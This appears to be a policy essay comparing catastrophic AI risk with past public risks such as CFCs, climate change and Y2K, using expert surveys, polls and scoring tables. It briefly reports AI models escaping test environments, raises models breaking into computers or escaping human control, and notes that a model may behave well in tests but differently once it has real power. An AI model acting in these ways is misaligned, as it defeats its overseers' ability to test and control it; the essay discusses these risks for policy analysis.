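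Estimates of the size of the danger vary widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which the experts saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. The experts thought that if governments and companies took no new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

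Those two thresholds are far apart. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would count as a loss of over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Some of the people who gave high probabilities may therefore have been expecting expensive cyberattacks rather than mass death.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 | Extinction through AI | By 2100 | About 0.4% |
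| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No limit | 5% |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | At least 10% |

The two individual estimates come from *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger and Nanda both work on AI safety, so they know the subject well but probably chose it because they were worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very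 near term.

Even the lowest of these estimates could justify a cheap enough measure. If the chance of extinction is only 0.4 per cent, a $10 billion programme that reduced it by a tenth would save about 3.3 million expected lives, at roughly $3,000 each. The assumed reduction of a tenth is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody has good evidence of how much any programme would reduce the risk. That uncertainty may matter more than whether the chance of extinction is 0.4 or 10 per cent.

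Researchers agree only partly on what would cause an AI catastrophe. The *Prioritization* study distinguishes people who use AI as a weapon from systems that are dangerous even if nobody intends harm, and lists competition between developers as another serious risk. CFCs destroyed ozone through one main series of reactions, so one kind of control could deal with them. Measures against a terrorist, a model that doesn't follow instructions and a reckless company have much less in common than measures against different CFCs did.

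Opinion on the remedy has moved towards caution. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Nothing in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, goes that far. The panel, writing before the summer's incidents, described wide disagreement about the likelihood of losing control and judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities this would require.

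### The case for resilience

The most developed dissent accepts that AI will be very powerful. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. They criticise both company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome these limits.

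They also expect powerful models to remain widely available. If so, a safety plan that depends on every developer aligning every model fails. They therefore want more resilience, which they call the most neglected kind of defence. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky also wanted more resilience, for risks in general.

This argument is persuasive for harms that depend on organisations adopting AI. For example, a hospital that delays buying an AI system also delays its exposure to the system's mistakes. The argument is less persuasive for a model that breaks into computers, because it can harm their owners even if they haven't adopted AI. Resilience, through better security and backups that an intruder can't reach, would still help there, but it would be of little use against a catastrophe that left nobody able to recover.

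Taken together, the four kinds of agreement look like this:

| Agreement on | State in late 2026 | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the danger is real | Broad, with some dissent | Climate change in the 1990s |
| How large it is | Very weak | Ozone loss before 1985 |
| What would cause it | Partial | CFCs in 1987 |
| What to do | Growing support for caution, but no agreed solution | Cancer in 1971 |

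The scoring rules use agreement on the cause, so AI scores mixed.

### Measures that exist and a solution that does not

Nobody knows how to align an AI system much more capable than people. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did "not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. On alignment alone, AI risk scores low on having a known fix, and the nearest comparison is the war on cancer.

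Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with spaceflight to show why AI accidents are hard to learn from. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, coolant and the pure oxygen in the cabin. They fixed the faults, and six of the seven missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. An AI developer whose model misbehaves usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The comparison exaggerates the ignorance of AI researchers, who can now examine some of what happens inside a model, but the obstacle it identifies is real.

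Several other measures are possible now. Evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Better security can make it harder for thieves to steal a model or for the model to escape. Governments could give researchers more time by limiting how quickly companies increase their models' abilities. These measures resemble the precautions biologists took with recombinant DNA, when they sealed their laboratories before they knew which experiments were dangerous.

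But the biologists could work with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, whereas AI companies want to sell models that work everywhere. Testing AI models can itself be dangerous, since some of the models that caused alarm in the summer had escaped from test environments. Evaluators may also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that governments and companies would adopt practical precautions, the number of risks the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The five included dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and the experts put none of the 24 risks below 5 per cent. These estimates are opinions, and the experts could not observe the precautions at work. Still, the estimates suggest that specialists consider the available measures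 worthwhile but insufficient, so the fix as a whole gets a mixed score.

Partial measures can also do harm if people mistake them for a solution. Airport screening reassured many travellers although it routinely missed weapons. A certificate from an AI auditor could give the same false reassurance if the auditor checked only that the company followed its own rules.

### Divided companies and a rival abroad

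The AI industry is split. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported a slower pace, while those of Meta and Nvidia have resisted one. Industry opposition therefore gets a mixed score. The closest case is the CFC industry in 1987, which was divided over a treaty.

DuPont could replace CFCs with a more profitable chemical. An AI company that slows down has no such replacement to sell, and it may lose customers to a rival that keeps going. It might still prefer a rule that binds everyone, as DuPont did. Suppose five companies are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system. If one stops, another will probably build the system a little later, so the company that stopped loses business and the danger hardly changes. If all five stop, the danger falls sharply and none loses ground to the others.

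China makes such an agreement much harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt this work and says the halt would have to include every relevant company and government. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and limits on the supply of advanced chips might put similar pressure on a country that refused to join an AI treaty. But Trump's speech at the United Nations suggests he thinks AI will decide which country dominates the world, and no government thought that about CFCs.

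Public opinion gives companies some reason to cooperate. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But survey respondents give up nothing by answering this way, and they might change their minds if an opponent persuaded them that standards would let China take the lead or put them out of work.

### Who will keep pressing?

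Campaign groups, safety researchers and political donors have worked on AI risk for years, and some company employees have joined them in public. But AI has nothing like the AIDS movement, whose members were fighting for their own lives. The people with the most to lose from AI also have little direct control. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered the public and AI users most vulnerable to AI's risks, but thought developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for reducing them.

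Public attention to AI risk has also faded before. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large experiments. Sinha considers this harmful because talk of rogue minds distracts people from the ordinary ways companies and governments misuse AI. The repetition may also mean that campaigners can keep public attention on an issue for years without getting a law passed. AI risk gets a mixed score on constituencies, much as climate change did in 1997.

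Another resemblance to climate change is developing. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives these figures for the share of Americans who were concerned:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

A small conservative lead has turned into a liberal lead of 17 points. The data Travis M. described showed no significant political divide as recently as October 2025. If AI safety becomes a liberal cause, each change of government could reverse policy on it.

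Unlike with guns, the partisan division over AI has not yet extended to the remedy. In AP-NORC's poll, 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, and similar shares of both parties wanted it kept under human control. Thirty-nine per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. A politician from either party could still take up the issue without contradicting most of that party's voters.

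### Adding up the scores

| Feature | Score for AI | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Dread | High | Nuclear power |
| Visible victims | Low | CFCs |
| Constituency | Mixed | Climate change |
| Agreement on cause | Mixed | CFCs |
| Available fix | Mixed, or low for alignment alone | Recombinant DNA, or cancer for alignment |
| Industry opposition | Mixed | CFCs |

Catastrophic AI risk scores 3 out of 6 on dread, victims and constituency combined, counting 2 points for a high score and 1 for a mixed one. Only two of the six historical cases with totals below 5 led to a large surge: CFCs and the year 2000 fault, where businesses had their own reasons to act. A deadly disaster that people blamed on AI could raise the total to 5. Every case that scored at least 5 led to a large surge, but the disaster would not make the surge better targeted.

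AI's scores for agreement, the fix and weak opposition also add up to 3, a total that no historical case had. All the well-targeted surges scored 4 or more, and no case that scored 2 or less was well targeted. Which group AI joins depends on how one scores the fix. If evaluation, security and a slower pace are good enough to count as a ready fix, AI joins the higher-scoring group, which contains the successes. If only alignment counts, it joins the lower-scoring group.

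Comparing all six features at once gives a similar picture. Each step between low, mixed and high counts as 1, so two identical cases differ by 0 and two opposite ones by 12:

| Past case | Targeting | Difference from AI | Difference if only alignment counts as the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Good | 2 | 3 |
| Love Canal | Mixed | 3 | 4 |
| German reactors | Poor | 3 | 4 |
| Climate change | Mixed | 4 | 3 |
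| Terrorism after 2001 | Poor | 4 | 5 |
| Year 2000 fault | Mixed | 5 | 6 |
| Large asteroids | Good | 5 | 6 |

CFCs are the closest match to catastrophic AI risk, but climate change is equally close if only alignment counts as the fix. The differences are small enough that changing one disputed score could alter the ranking. The method also weights every feature equally, although the historical cases suggest that a ready fix matters more for targeting than visible victims do.

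### Where the comparisons break down

Ozone is the most encouraging comparison for AI, partly because a few companies could do most of what was needed in both cases. But with ozone, governments could start with a weak treaty and strengthen it three years later as the evidence improved. They could also measure how much CFCs had already damaged the ozone layer. No instrument can measure how close the world is to losing control of AI. There may also be less time, since Dario Amodei thought that a very damaging attack might be possible within 6 to 12 months. An AI treaty that needed several revisions could become strong enough too late.

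Nuclear power is a useful precedent for inspecting AI. American reactor owners policed one another because an accident at any plant could have closed them all, and AI companies may now feel a similar pressure. However, a stolen AI model can run on any suitable computers, whereas a reactor stays where its owner built it. Evaluators also don't fully understand how AI models work, while nuclear inspectors understand the physics of a reactor's core.

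The German reactor closures are also a warning for people who want to stop AI. Coal plants that were already killing people replaced much of the lost nuclear power. If only the most careful AI companies stopped, less careful ones might take their place. This counts against a halt by a few companies, but not against one that covers all serious developers. However, a halt that broad would delay medical and scientific progress.

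Those who expect little from governments often cite climate change, where decades of scientific agreement led to weak action. Like climate change, AI risk is costly to address, involves international rivalry and is becoming more politically divisive. But carbon dioxide comes from nearly every farm, vehicle and factory, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Regulators could supervise those companies without changing how everyone else lives, though this advantage will shrink if the cost of building dangerous models keeps falling. Climate change also does its damage over decades, so late action still prevents some of it, whereas late action on AI might prevent nothing.

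The search for large asteroids shows that experts can win support for dealing with a catastrophe that has had no victims. But the search cost about $4 million a year, and no company makes money from asteroids. The danger from asteroids also stays the same while astronomers look for them, whereas AI becomes more capable while researchers study it, and some of their work may help to improve it. When an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth rises from 1 to 3 per cent, astronomers can say which observations changed the figure and when they will know more. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and no similar observation will settle it.

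Engineers discovered the year 2000 fault and explained it to everyone else, much as with AI risk. But the fault had a fixed date, and any owner could set a clock forward to see what would fail. Companies can test an AI model, but one that behaves well in tests may behave differently once it has real power. Owners of old computers also had good reason to pay for repairs because they would suffer most of the damage, whereas an AI company would suffer only a small part of the damage from a global catastrophe.

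If no AI catastrophe occurs, people will probably argue about whether the precautions were necessary, as they did about the Y2K computer repairs in January 2000. Critics of those repairs could point to countries that had done little and come to no harm. But a model that escaped human control could affect every country at once, so there would be no unprotected world to compare with ours.
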